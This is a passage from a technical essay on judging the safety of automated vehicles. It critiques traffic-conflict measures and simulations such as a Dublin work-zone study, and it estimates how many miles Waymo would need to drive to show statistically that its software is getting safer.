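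*Post-encroachment time* (PET) suits vehicles whose paths cross. It is the time between the first vehicle leaving the crossing point and the second one arriving there. If a cyclist reaches the point 1.2 seconds after a turning car clears it, the PET is 1.2 seconds. *PRISA* (Bang, Abubakr and colleagues, 2026) is a system that monitors junctions with roadside laser sensors. It uses TTC for cars that follow one another, and a version of PET based on predicted paths for crossing traffic and pedestrians.

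Some researchers also calculate how hard the second vehicle would have to brake to stop before the crossing point. The required deceleration is the vehicle's speed squared divided by twice its distance from that point. A car travelling at 8 metres per second, 20 metres from the point, would have to slow by 1.6 metres per second every second, which is gentle braking. At 5 metres, it would have to slow by 6.4 metres per second every second, which is close to an emergency stop.

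### How the threshold changes the count

The US Federal Highway Administration's software for finding conflicts in simulated traffic has default thresholds of 1.5 seconds for time to collision (TTC) and 5 seconds for post-encroachment time (PET). Miqdady, de Oña and colleagues (2023), in *Studying traffic safety during the transition period*, note that these defaults come from research on human drivers. Several simulation studies use lower TTC thresholds of 1, 0.75 or 0.5 seconds when the following car is automated, so fewer events count as conflicts.

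The reason for using a lower threshold for automated cars is that a computer can react faster than a person, so a gap that alarms a human driver may be routine for an automated car. But part of the automated cars' measured advantage then comes from the threshold itself. If near misses were spread evenly between 0 and 1.5 seconds, halving the threshold to 0.75 seconds would remove half of the automated cars' conflicts without any change in how they drove. Faster reactions may justify expecting fewer crashes from the same near misses, but a study should make that argument separately and report near misses on the same scale for both kinds of driver.

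### How well conflicts predict crashes

Conflict counts are useful for judging safety only if more conflicts go with more crashes. There is reasonable evidence that they do for human drivers. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) compared hard braking, which cars and smartphones can record cheaply, with police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Road segments with more hard braking tended to have more crashes, even after the analysis controlled for road class, ramps and changes in the number of lanes. Bang and colleagues also cite research that found a significant correlation between simulated conflicts and real crashes at junctions with traffic lights.

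The relationship is weak, though. *Network-level Safety Metrics for Overall Traffic Safety Assessment* (2022) found correlations of 0.09 to 0.38 between crash counts and one measure based on TTC, where 1 is a perfect match. The average TTC of all traffic had almost no correlation with crash counts (0.004 to 0.08). Most cars are in no danger at any given moment, so the few close calls barely change the average.

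Conflict rates also depend on traffic volume. According to *Physical models of traffic safety at crossings* (2023), the number of crossing conflicts in light traffic is proportional to the product of the two traffic flows. If traffic doubles on both roads, conflicts quadruple, even if everyone drives as carefully as before. The simulated conflicts in that study differed from the pattern of real crashes.

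For these reasons, *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) recommends validating a conflict measure for each type of road, traffic condition and conflict. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning* (2026) compares crash frequencies predicted from simulations of junctions in Leeds with the crashes that police recorded within 20 metres of each junction from 2021 to 2023.

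Even a measure that works well for human drivers may not support a comparison between humans and machines, because the two may turn conflicts into crashes at different rates. Suppose human drivers crash once in every 20,000 conflicts. An automated car that brakes faster might crash once in every 50,000, so if it had 10% fewer conflicts than human drivers, it would have 64% fewer crashes. Another automated car might keep its distance from everything it detects but occasionally fail to detect a stopped truck. If it had half as many conflicts as human drivers but crashed once in every 5,000 conflicts, it would have twice as many crashes.

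Some dangerous behaviour produces no conflict, so it would not appear in the count. One example is a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus when no child is crossing.

### The Dublin work-zone simulation

In *Planning Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering in Work Zones Through Game-Theoretic Trajectory Generation*, Nour, Sarkar and Zaki (2026) tested whether a better way of planning lane changes would reduce conflicts where roadworks close a lane. They used SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, to model a 7-kilometre southbound stretch of the M50, a motorway around Dublin, with the leftmost of its four lanes closed for 1 kilometre. They simulated the heavy traffic between 3:00 and 3:30 pm.

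Their planner treats each merge as a game between two cars: the one that has to leave the closed lane, and the nearest car behind it in the lane it wants to enter. The planner generates possible six-second paths for both, such as merging, waiting or carrying on. It then scores each pair of paths from each car's point of view:

Score = 10 × (0.5 × safety + 0.2 × progress + 0.3 × traffic)

Each component runs from 0 to 1. Safety depends on the distance between the two cars, progress on how far the car travels, and traffic on avoiding sudden braking. For example, merging immediately might get 0.4 for safety, 0.9 for progress and 0.8 for traffic, which gives an overall score of 6.2. Waiting might get 1.0, 0.5 and 0.6, which gives 7.8.

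Each car's best path depends on the other car's path, so the planner searches for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of paths where neither car could do better by changing only its own. The cars follow those paths for two seconds, and then the planner repeats the search from their new positions.

Nour and colleagues compared this planner with SUMO's standard lane-changing model, once with cars they labelled Level 2 and once with cars they labelled Level 4. They ran each version with the same ten random seeds, which fix the chance events in a run, so each comparison was between two versions of the same traffic.

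| Measure | Level | Standard model | Game-theoretic planner | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts per minute | 2 | 525.5 | 342.9 | 35% lower | 0.005 |
| Conflicts per minute | 4 | 288.4 | 286.1 | 0.8% lower | 0.82 |
| Share of TTC readings under 2 seconds | 2 | 27.97% | 6.18% | 78% lower | 0.0085 |
| Share of TTC readings under 2 seconds | 4 | 2.76% | 0.31% | 89% lower | 0.27 |
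| TTC that 5% of readings fall below | 2 | 0.62 s | 1.97 s | 1.35 s higher | 0.048 |
| TTC that 5% of readings fall below | 4 | 11.51 s | 16.05 s | 4.54 s higher | 0.15 |

The conflict counts are for cars in neighbouring lanes, and the TTC figures are for cars following one another in the same lane.

At Level 2, the planner clearly reduced both kinds of risk. At Level 4, none of the changes was statistically significant. Nour and colleagues conclude that fully automated vehicles already interact stably in a work zone, "leaving limited room for improvement". That conclusion depends on whether the simulated cars resemble real Level 4 cars, whether their conflict rate is low, and whether Nour and colleagues interpret the p-values correctly.

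### What separates Level 2 from Level 4 in the simulation

SAE's levels specify who supervises the car and who handles a failure, but in the simulation, Level 2 and Level 4 cars differ only in how they follow other cars and change lanes.

| Setting | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Car-following model | Cooperative adaptive cruise control | Intelligent Driver Model |
| Target headway | 0.8 s | 0.6 s |
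| Minimum gap | 1.5 m | 1 m |
| Willingness to make room for merging cars (0 to 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Random imperfection in driving | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The simulated Level 2 cars have no human supervisor who could miss an error, grab the wheel or look at a phone, and the Level 4 cars have no minimal risk condition or remote assistance. A reader couldn't tell from the settings alone which cars were meant to have a human in charge. The simulation therefore compares two styles of automated driving, and it can't show how much safer a car becomes when its maker takes over responsibility from the driver.

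Even as a comparison of driving styles, the study can't show why the Level 4 cars had fewer conflicts, because they differed from the Level 2 cars in four settings at once. Nour and colleagues credit the Level 4 cars with keeping a safe gap, but their settings allow those cars to follow more closely than the Level 2 cars. The advantage may come from the car-following model or from the Level 4 cars being more likely to let other vehicles in.

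The high TTC values at Level 4 are also less reassuring than they seem. At 100 kilometres per hour, a headway of 0.6 seconds is a gap of about 17 metres. While both cars hold the same speed, the follower has no TTC, so the pair adds nothing to the count of dangerous readings. But if the leader brakes hard and the follower has equally good brakes, the follower must start braking within about 0.6 seconds to avoid a crash. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would brake too late. The simulated cars can brake in time because their settings don't include the delay of a camera that detects the brake lights late.

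Simulated Level 4 cars don't have to drive this way. Andreotti and Selpi used the same Intelligent Driver Model for their autonomous cars but gave them a headway of 1.5 seconds and a minimum gap of 2 metres. At 100 kilometres per hour, those cars would stay about 44 metres behind the car in front. How closely autonomous cars follow can therefore differ by a factor of 2.5 between two studies that use the same model.

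### Whether 288 conflicts a minute is low

The Level 4 rate is 45% below the Level 2 rate with the standard lane-changing model, but only 16% below it when the Level 2 cars use the new planner. A rate of 288 conflicts a minute adds up to about 8,650 in half an hour. If around 100 vehicles a minute pass through the three open lanes, that is nearly three conflicts per vehicle.

Miqdady and colleagues simulated a 20-kilometre stretch of motorway near Granada, Spain, and found an average of 192 conflicts an hour when every car was at Level 4. The Dublin rate is about 90 times higher. Much of the difference must come from the conditions. The Spanish traffic was flowing freely with no lane closed, and Miqdady and colleagues counted a Level 4 conflict only when the TTC was below 0.75 seconds, while Nour and colleagues used a threshold of 2 seconds. A rate from one simulation can therefore be called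 high or low only for specified traffic conditions and a specified definition of a conflict, and this comparison doesn't show that either rate is right.

At 288 a minute, Level 4 conflicts were frequent enough for the planner to reduce them. The lack of a change therefore needs an explanation other than a *floor effect*, in which a count can hardly fall because it is already close to zero.

One explanation is that the planner duplicates what the Level 4 cars were already doing. Their cooperation setting was at its maximum, so they slowed down or sped up to make room for merging cars, which is much of what the planner achieves for Level 2 cars. A different planner might still produce improvements that this one doesn't.

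The definition of a conflict is another possible explanation. Nour and colleagues count a near miss when the TTC is under 2 seconds or when the "time gap" is under 1 m, a unit of distance rather than time. If they meant 1 metre, the threshold equals the minimum gap in the Level 4 settings. If they meant 1 second, it is longer than the 0.6-second headway those cars aim for. In either case, a car could follow its settings exactly and still be at or below the threshold. Many of the 288 conflicts might then be ordinary close driving, which a lane-change planner would not change.

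An assessor would also need to know whether a two-second near miss is counted once or at each of its 20 time steps. Counting every step could produce alarming totals even if few cars came close to colliding.

### What the p-values can show

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the planner had no effect. A small value, such as 0.005 for Level 2 conflicts, means that chance would rarely produce such a difference. A large value can mean that the planner has no effect, or that the runs varied too much for ten of them to reveal a real one.

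A rough confidence interval, calculated from the means, the p-values and the number of runs, helps to distinguish these possibilities. For Level 4 conflicts, the 95% interval extends from a 9% reduction to a 7% increase. This is fairly good evidence that the planner has little effect on conflicts between neighbouring lanes at Level 4, and it rules out anything like the 35% reduction at Level 2. The interval doesn't show whether a different planner, a longer headway or a lower speed limit would reduce the 288 conflicts.

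The share of TTC readings under 2 seconds fell by 89% at Level 4, compared with 78% at Level 2, but the p-value for the Level 4 drop was 0.27. The interval runs from the complete elimination of these readings to an increase of more than 80%, so the planner may have removed nearly all of the remaining danger between cars in the same lane, or made it worse. Nour and colleagues suggest that Level 4 "may already operate safely", but ten runs with this much variation can't support a conclusion either way.

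The variation between runs could be important. Suppose the share fell by 21 percentage points in one run and by 0.4 points in each of the other nine. The average fall would be 2.46 points, almost exactly the published figure, and the p-value would be about 0.26. So the results would fit a simulation in which Level 4 traffic without the planner was calm in nine runs and went badly wrong in the tenth, and the planner prevented that failure. They would also fit other patterns, and we would need the individual runs to know which is right. A test based on the average of ten runs is poorly suited to finding a rare bad run, which is what a safety engineer most wants to find.

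The absolute change is only 2.45 percentage points at Level 4, compared with nearly 22 at Level 2. Someone choosing where to install the planner first should therefore choose the Level 2 cars, but the small change at Level 4 doesn't mean the Level 4 cars are safe.

### What other simulations found

Nour and colleagues took their traffic model and the main differences between the levels from Guériau and Dusparic (2020), who simulated human-driven, Level 2 and Level 4 cars together on a motorway, a national road and an urban network. Miqdady and colleagues report that conflicts in that study rose by 30% when few cars were automated and fell by 50% to 80% when many were. Congestion affected the number of conflicts more than the share of automated cars did.

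Those results don't show a low conflict rate for Level 4 either. Guériau and Dusparic reported only the change in total conflicts, so the effect of the Level 4 cars can't be separated from that of the Level 2 cars. They also counted a conflict when TTC fell below 1.5 seconds if a human was driving the following car, but below 0.75 seconds if that car was automated. In their most automated traffic, 70% of the cars were automated, so if near misses were spread evenly below 1.5 seconds, the lower threshold alone would cut the count by about 35% (0.7 × 0.5). That could account for a large part of the reported reduction, but it also makes the 30% increase at low shares of automated cars more striking, since conflicts rose despite the lower threshold.

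Simulations of roads with only Level 4 cars give widely different results. Miqdady and colleagues found 94.1% fewer conflicts than with human drivers. They cite Papadoulis and colleagues, who found a reduction of 90% to 94% on a motorway, and El-Hansali and colleagues, who found a reduction of only 8.6% on a six-lane freeway. Those two cited studies used the same 1.5-second threshold, so it can't explain the gap between them. Xie and colleagues, who applied one threshold to every type of car, found that more automation could increase conflicts.

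Miqdady and colleagues object that Xie and colleagues left out communication between vehicles and ignored the faster reactions of automated cars. The objection is fair if such communication becomes common, but it also means the result depends on what researchers assume a Level 4 car can do. Miqdady and colleagues gave their own Level 4 cars very short reaction times, very little aggression and a communication link to other cars. They based some settings on the consensus of earlier simulation studies, but agreement among simulations that share settings is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent measurements.

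### A simulation that includes the human driver

Xu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety*, modelled drivers taking over from Level 2 automation, which the Dublin simulation leaves out. They simulated roadworks on Shanghai's Outer Ring Expressway, with two of the four lanes in one direction closed. When an automated car could not merge in time, it prompted its driver to take over.

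The simulated driver needs time to become fully aware of the traffic. An attentive driver starts at about 70% of normal performance and an inattentive one at about 30%, and both improve by roughly 20 percentage points per second. The inattentive driver therefore takes about 3.5 seconds to recover fully, and a car at 80 kilometres per hour travels 78 metres in that time. If the driver doesn't take over within the time allowed, the car brakes to a stop, and the traffic behind has to avoid it.

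As the share of automated cars rose from 0% to 100%, conflicts involving a single vehicle fell, but conflicts between vehicles tended to rise, as did the total number of conflicts. Handovers also became much more frequent. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say Level 2 and 3 automation makes work zones safer, and that it may make them more dangerous in bad conditions.

Their finding about the share of automated cars is better supported than some of their others. They tested 18 combinations of settings, twice each, and these included every share once at each of three traffic volumes. They never tested the most attentive drivers in the heaviest traffic, so lighter traffic may partly explain why those drivers had the fewest conflicts. The same problem affects their finding that conflicts were lowest with a 10-second threshold for takeover requests, which they also never tested in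 the heaviest traffic.

The model also suits Level 3 better than Level 2, since its cars alert the driver before they stop driving. A Level 2 driver may have to notice the problem without any warning, so the study probably understates the danger of these handovers. It still shows that adding a driver to the simulation can reverse the expected benefit of automation. If the Dublin simulation has no supervising driver, its 525 conflicts a minute for Level 2 cars can't be a realistic baseline for supervised driving.

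### Conflicts measured on real roads

With recordings of real traffic, researchers don't have to assume how a Level 4 car drives. In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) used public datasets from Waymo and from the ride-hailing company Lyft, which tested self-driving cars in Palo Alto, California. They found about 2,600 encounters in which two vehicles' paths crossed or merged at junctions with a stop sign on every approach, where drivers have to negotiate who goes first.

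The table gives averages for the Waymo dataset. The measurements describe the margin the second vehicle had when it reached the point where the paths met.

| Who went first, then second | PET, crossing | PET, merging | Lowest TTC, crossing | Lowest TTC, merging | Braking needed, crossing | Braking needed, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, then human | 4.08 s | 3.97 s | 5.08 s | 6.30 s | 0.53 m/s² | 0.58 m/s² |
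| Human, then Waymo | 5.33 s | 4.73 s | 5.37 s | 6.88 s | 0.39 m/s² | 0.38 m/s² |
| Waymo, then human | 3.83 s | 3.43 s | 4.53 s | 5.05 s | 0.69 m/s² | 0.89 m/s² |

When a Waymo car went second, it arrived later than a human driver and needed less braking. Its minimum time to collision (TTC) was slightly higher than a human's, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The Lyft cars were much more cautious, with a post-encroachment time (PET) above 7 seconds, compared with about 4.7 seconds for human drivers in the same dataset. These measurements suggest that real Level 4 cars keep larger margins than people do, whereas modelling them with a shorter headway than a Level 2 car assumes the opposite.

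The margins were smaller when a human driver went second, after a Waymo car. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that people find automated cars hard to predict and brake late because they can't tell whether the car is yielding. That is plausible, but the data don't show what the drivers were thinking. They may have understood that the Waymo car was going first and followed it closely because they trusted it. Even the highest average, 0.89 metres per second squared, is very gentle braking. In the crash records, other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind no more often than they hit human-driven cars, so there is no sign that the smaller margins lead to more collisions.

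This study can't show whether Level 4 conflict rates are low. Rahmani and colleagues counted an encounter as a conflict if the PET was under 10 seconds and at least one vehicle changed speed by more than 3 metres per second. They chose 10 seconds because a 5-second limit would have excluded many merges in which a cautious automated car waited. The longer limit suits a study of how drivers negotiate, but it means most of their conflicts were ordinary, safe encounters. Averages over such encounters are a poor guide to the few that nearly ended in a crash.

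The datasets also consist of short clips, up to 20 seconds long for Waymo and Lyft. Researchers can compare encounters within the clips, but they would need a representative sample of all the driving to calculate a conflict rate per mile. The only human drivers in the clips are those who happened to be near an automated car, and they may have driven differently because of it. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that sensor noise may also have biased the results.

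Argoverse 2, another public dataset, has the same limitation, with clips of 11 seconds. Rahmani and colleagues describe an earlier study of crossing conflicts in Argoverse 2, which also found that automated cars left larger margins when they went second. But that study mixed junctions with other places, such as car park exits, where one driver clearly had to give way. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) uses the same dataset to study how pedestrians avoid automated and human-driven cars. It selects high-risk encounters by TTC, so it can show how pedestrians respond to danger but not how often automated cars create it.

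*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) comes closer to giving a rate. It covers every actual and simulated contact in millions of miles of automated driving, and lists only one simulated case, and no actual ones, in which the Waymo car ran into the vehicle ahead. Simulated contacts are useful because they include collisions that a safety driver may have prevented. But they leave out near misses that the software resolved by itself, and the data describe cars from six years ago.

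A fixed camera at a junction could provide a fairer comparison, because it would record robotaxis and human drivers in the same traffic and an analyst could apply one definition of a conflict to both. The main obstacle has been finding a few seconds of danger in hours of video. *AgenticConflictLens* (Khalili, Moshfeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that searches for possible conflicts and then checks each one, rejecting cases where road users are merely close together or are moving apart. In a test on 96 hours of video from Bellevue, Washington, and New York City, the system examined only about a tenth of the video closely. It scored 0.84 in Bellevue and 0.80 in New York, on a scale where 1 means no missed conflicts and no false alarms.

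Such a system would still make mistakes, but they would matter less in a comparison. If it missed a fifth of the conflicts for both robotaxis and human drivers, both rates would be too low but their ratio would be unchanged. An analyst would have to check that it didn't miss a larger share for one group, which could happen if robotaxis braked so smoothly that their near misses were harder to spot.

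## Showing a further safety gain when the rate is already low

Human drivers crash often enough that data from a large robotaxi fleet can show fairly soon that the fleet crashes less often. Showing that the fleet's new software is safer than its old software is much harder, because crashes are infrequent with either version and the count has little room to fall (a floor effect).

Up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had about 0.011 serious crashes per million miles (three in 271.3 million miles), compared with 0.21 for its human benchmark. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), or about 208 million a year. If every one of those miles replaces a mile of average human driving, Waymo's cars prevent about 41 serious crashes a year. New software that halved the cars' own crash rate would prevent about one more a year.

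When serious crashes are this rare, even a perfect record would not prove much. Suppose the old software has three serious crashes and the new software has none over the same distance. If the two were equally safe, each crash would be equally likely to happen under either version, and all three would happen under the same version a quarter of the time. The old software needs at least six crashes, and the new software none, for the difference to pass the usual test of statistical significance, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm. At Waymo's rate, six serious crashes take about 540 million miles.

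### How many crashes a comparison needs

Real improvements are rarely perfect, so a comparison usually needs many more than six crashes. The number depends on *statistical power*, the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, meaning one that looks for a deterioration as well as an improvement. If both versions drive the same distance, the older one must have roughly this many crashes:

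Crashes needed = 3.92 ÷ (1 − √r)²

Here r is the new crash rate divided by the old one. If the new software halves the crash rate, r is 0.5 and the formula gives 46 crashes with the old software, and we would expect about 23 with the new.

The formula uses square roots because a random count typically varies by about its own square root, while the square root of the count varies by about a half, whatever the count's size. The difference between two such square roots varies by about 0.71. For 80% power, the true difference has to be 2.8 times that, or 1.98. If the old software has N crashes on average and the new software has rN, the difference between their square roots is √N × (1 − √r). Setting this equal to 1.98 and squaring gives the formula.

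Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives the same formula with 3.92 rounded up to 4. It also gives a "Rule of 50", under which detecting a halving of a rare risk takes about 50 events in the control group. According to the page, such results are ballpark estimates. They are least reliable for very large improvements, where the counts are too small for the approximation. For a perfect new version, the formula requires only four crashes, but the coin-toss calculation gives a minimum of six.

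The formula does not include mileage, so an analyst needs 46 crashes to detect a halving, however long they take to happen. The required distance is therefore 46 divided by the starting crash rate per mile. If the starting rate is a tenth as high, the fleet has to drive ten times as far to show the same percentage improvement.

| Outcome and starting rate | Crashes per million miles | Miles per version to detect a halving | Time at 4 million miles a week |
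|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes, human benchmark | 0.21 | 220 million | 1 year |
| Serious crashes, Waymo | 0.011 | 4.1 billion | 20 years |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle, Waymo | 0.29 | 160 million | 9 months |
| Any injury, Waymo | 0.67 | 70 million | 4 months |

These times are for each version, so testing two versions one after the other takes twice as long. A bigger fleet would shorten them, but even if Waymo reaches its planned 20,000 cars and its miles grow fivefold, driving 4.1 billion miles would take about four years, much longer than any company keeps the same software.

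The estimate of 4.1 billion miles is very uncertain because it rests on three crashes, a count inferred from Waymo's percentages. The count is worth checking against Waymo's downloadable data before using the estimate in a safety case. Even if three is right, the required distance could be anywhere from 1.4 billion to 20 billion miles because the count is so small.

Smaller improvements need far more driving.

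| Reduction in the crash rate | Crashes needed with the old software | Miles per version, any injury | Miles per version, serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16 | 23 million | 1.4 billion |
| 50% | 46 | 70 million | 4.1 billion |
| 20% | 352 | 525 million | 32 billion |
| 10% | 1,489 | 2.2 billion | 135 billion |

A developer that cut its injury-crash rate by 10% with each of seven successive updates would more than halve the rate overall. It could prove the total gain with 70 million miles driven before the updates and 70 million after, but it would need billions of miles to prove the gain from any single update.

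### What has changed since Kalra and Paddock

Estimates like these go back to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. They estimated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show how safe they are compared with human drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. A fleet with no deaths would need to drive 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet's death rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers, using a one-sided test with 80% power, would take 11 billion miles.

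At the time, Google had 55 self-driving cars, which had covered about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 518 years to cover 11 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not simply "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale.

Waymo now drives nearly ten times as far in a year as that imaginary fleet would have. Its improvement over human drivers is also much larger than 20%, and a larger difference takes far less driving to detect. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% improvement over their human rate of reported injuries would take 161 million miles. Showing an 80% improvement would take fewer than 10 million. Their pessimism about injuries therefore mattered less than it seemed to in 2016. However, they were asking what a company could prove before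 launching its service, and Waymo collected most of its evidence afterward.

The warning about deaths in *Driving to Safety* still holds. The paper calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no worse than the national human average. Waymo has driven almost that far, at 271.3 million miles, but showing that a fleet is safer than the average would take more.

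Kalra and Paddock also observed in 2016 that performance becomes harder to assess as cars improve. This problem is now greater when comparing two versions of Waymo's software than when comparing machines with people, because the older version also has too few crashes to be a well-measured benchmark. Waymo shows that once the human comparison group has more than 100 million miles, adding more hardly narrows the uncertainty, because almost all of it comes from the robotaxis' few crashes. Even if an analyst knew Waymo's current serious crash rate exactly, new software that halved it would need to drive about 2 billion miles to show the gain.

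A company might try to show only that an update is no worse than the old software. Kalra and Paddock mention this test, called a non-inferiority test, as a way to reduce the driving needed. To rule out a doubling of the serious crash rate when the two versions are in fact equally safe, each version would still have to drive far enough to have about 26 serious crashes, which is more than 2 billion miles at Waymo's rate.

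### Waymo's successive data releases

Waymo published three sets of safety figures in 2026, and its reduction in serious crashes grew each time.

| Date published | Miles covered | Serious crashes below the benchmark | Reduction | Implied number of Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | 170 million | 35 | 92% | 3 |
| 24 June | 220.6 million | 47 | 94% | 3 |
| 24 September | 271.3 million | 55 | 95% | 3 |

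The last column is calculated from the two before it. For September, 55 fewer crashes is a 95% reduction, which implies 58 crashes under the human benchmark and three for Waymo. The percentage seems to have risen because the number of crashes expected under the benchmark kept growing while Waymo's count stayed at three. With one more serious crash, the September figure would have been 93%, and the headline percentage would have fallen instead of rising.

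Waymo's cars drove 50.7 million miles between the end of March and the end of June, apparently without a new serious crash. At the rate up to March, we would expect 0.7 serious crashes over that distance, and there would be none about half the time. Even at twice that rate, there would be none a quarter of the time. According to Columbia University's page, when no events occur in n trials, the true rate could be as high as 3 ÷ n. For 50.7 million miles, that is 0.059 per million miles, more than four times Waymo's rate up to March. These three months are therefore compatible with a large improvement or a serious deterioration.

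A record of no serious crashes is much better evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, who would have had around ten such crashes over the same distance. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would be extremely unlikely to have had none.

Injury crashes are numerous enough for a rough comparison between periods. The published reductions imply 156 injury crashes up to March and 183 up to June, so 27 occurred in the additional 50.7 million miles. That is 0.53 per million miles, 25% below the earlier rate of 0.71. If the two periods were equally safe, a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in five.

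The gap is probably also due to Waymo's cars driving more in places where human drivers crash less, unless Waymo revised the underlying human data. At the human benchmark rate, there would have been 863 injury crashes over the miles driven up to March and 1,024 over the miles up to June. This implies a human rate of about 3.2 crashes per million miles for the added miles, compared with 3.9 for the earlier ones. Adjusting for this difference reduces the improvement from 25% to about 7%.

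The evidence for a single city is weaker still. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026). *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record* (Perez, 2026) also describes the record there as improving, with caveats. Waymo's figures show about 47 injury crashes in Los Angeles in the 51.8 million miles up to March and 11 in the next 15.3 million. The rate fell by about a fifth, but even if it had not changed, the chance of 11 or fewer crashes in those 15.3 million miles would be more than one in four.

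In June, Waymo described its results as consistent and did not claim that its cars had become safer. That was the better description, but three serious crashes are too few to show that the results are consistent, and Waymo's description rests mainly on injuries and airbag deployments.

### What else blurs a gain

Two versions of the software rarely drive in the same conditions. Before its June announcement, Waymo had connected its service areas around San Francisco and started serving more airports. Waymo's cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so each newly mapped district changes what the crash rate measures. Freeways will change it again when Waymo adds them to the published comparison. An analyst can compare versions within the same districts and types of road, but then has fewer crashes to work with.

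The method of analysis can also change. In October 2024 Waymo began weighting its human benchmark by where its cars drive, which raised the injury benchmark by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 crashes per million miles, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). The new method is fairer, but for a fleet with an unchanged rate of 0.7, the calculated reduction would have risen from 76% to 82%. The same update added several older crashes to the injury count because someone had reported an injury of unknown severity. Anyone tracking progress has to recalculate the earlier periods with the current method.

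Software also changes too quickly for many injury crashes to accumulate between updates. If an update stays on the road for eight weeks, the fleet covers about 32 million miles and has about 21 injury crashes at the current rate. Comparing two counts that small gives an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the update cuts injury crashes by about two-thirds or doubles them. An update that made the cars 50% more dangerous could easily be replaced before anyone detected the increase from crash counts.

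Waymo deals with this by combining the miles from all its software versions, and argues that dividing them would reduce statistical power too much. The combined record is at least fairly recent, since more than half of the miles to June 2026 were driven in the nine months after September 2025, when the total was 127 million, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025).

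Crashes that other people cause make a safety gain harder to detect. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, and most of those appear to be other drivers hitting its cars. If new software can influence only half of all crashes and it halves those, the total falls by 25%. Detecting that drop takes 218 crashes, compared with 46 if the total had halved. At Waymo's injury rate, that is about 325 million miles per version instead of 70 million.

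Counting only the crashes that the software can influence would reduce this to about 140 million miles. But someone has to decide which crashes those are, and a company has an interest in the answer. Some rear-end crashes depend partly on how the car in front brakes, so excluding all rear-end crashes would hide any caused by an update that made the cars stop more abruptly.

Injuries per crash also depend on how many people are on board. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. Suppose 20% of crashes with an empty car injure someone, compared with 45% of crashes with someone on board. If the empty share of crashes rose from 40% to 50% between two versions, injuries per crash would fall by about 7% with no change in the driving.

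### Counting milder crashes

When serious crashes are already rare, the simplest way to show a further safety gain is to count a more common outcome. Showing a reduction in injury crashes takes about one-sixtieth of the miles needed for serious crashes, and showing one in airbag deployments takes about one twenty-sixth. Using these outcomes as a guide to serious crashes assumes that they all rise and fall together.

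Serious crashes may not fall when injury crashes do. Suppose an update prevents many low-speed bumps but makes the car slightly worse at judging oncoming traffic. Over 271 million miles, injury crashes could fall 20%, from 183 to 146, while serious ones doubled from three to six. That increase could easily be due to chance, so an analyst might miss the harm. This is less likely if the analyst separates the crashes by type and checks that the fall isn't confined to the mildest.

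Counting even milder crashes gives larger numbers but weaker evidence of safety. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reports to the federal government, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Reducing these crashes would save on repairs but would be weak evidence that the cars were preventing deaths.

Counts of minor crashes are also the most sensitive to reporting rules. Until June 2025, companies had to report crashes with any amount of property damage. Since then, they have generally had to report a driverless car's crash without injuries only if the damage exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the driverless car struck something. The total number of reported crashes would therefore fall after that date even if the cars drove exactly as before. Waymo stopped comparing all reported crashes with those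 of human drivers because no human benchmark follows the same rule.

### Counting conflicts

Counting conflicts takes far less driving than counting crashes. If a fleet had one conflict every 1,000 miles, its operator could detect a 5% improvement by driving about 6 million miles with each software version. Waymo's cars cover that distance in under two weeks. This method assumes that the same share of conflicts lead to crashes with both versions. That assumption is more reasonable for two versions of one system than for a machine and a person, because the sensors, brakes and definition of a conflict can all stay the same.

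A drop in conflicts is not reliable evidence of fewer crashes when a software update changes how well the car perceives the road. A version that kept larger gaps but missed stopped trucks twice as often could have fewer conflicts but more serious crashes. Developers also tend to tune software to whatever they measure, so a conflict measure becomes less informative once they use it as a target.

Conflicts also often come in clusters. One badly timed lane closure can produce dozens within minutes, but the formula treats them as independent. In the Dublin work-zone simulation, each run produced thousands of conflicts, but there were only ten independent runs to compare. An analyst should therefore count separate incidents, or compare whole days or places.

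### Replaying crashes in simulation

A simulation can run both versions of the software through the same reconstructed crashes, which removes any difference in roads, traffic or luck. The comparison then depends only on the crashes that one version avoids and the other does not. Suppose that, out of 100 crashes, the new software avoids ten that the old one did not, and has two that the old one avoided. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Collecting similar evidence on the road might take billions of miles.

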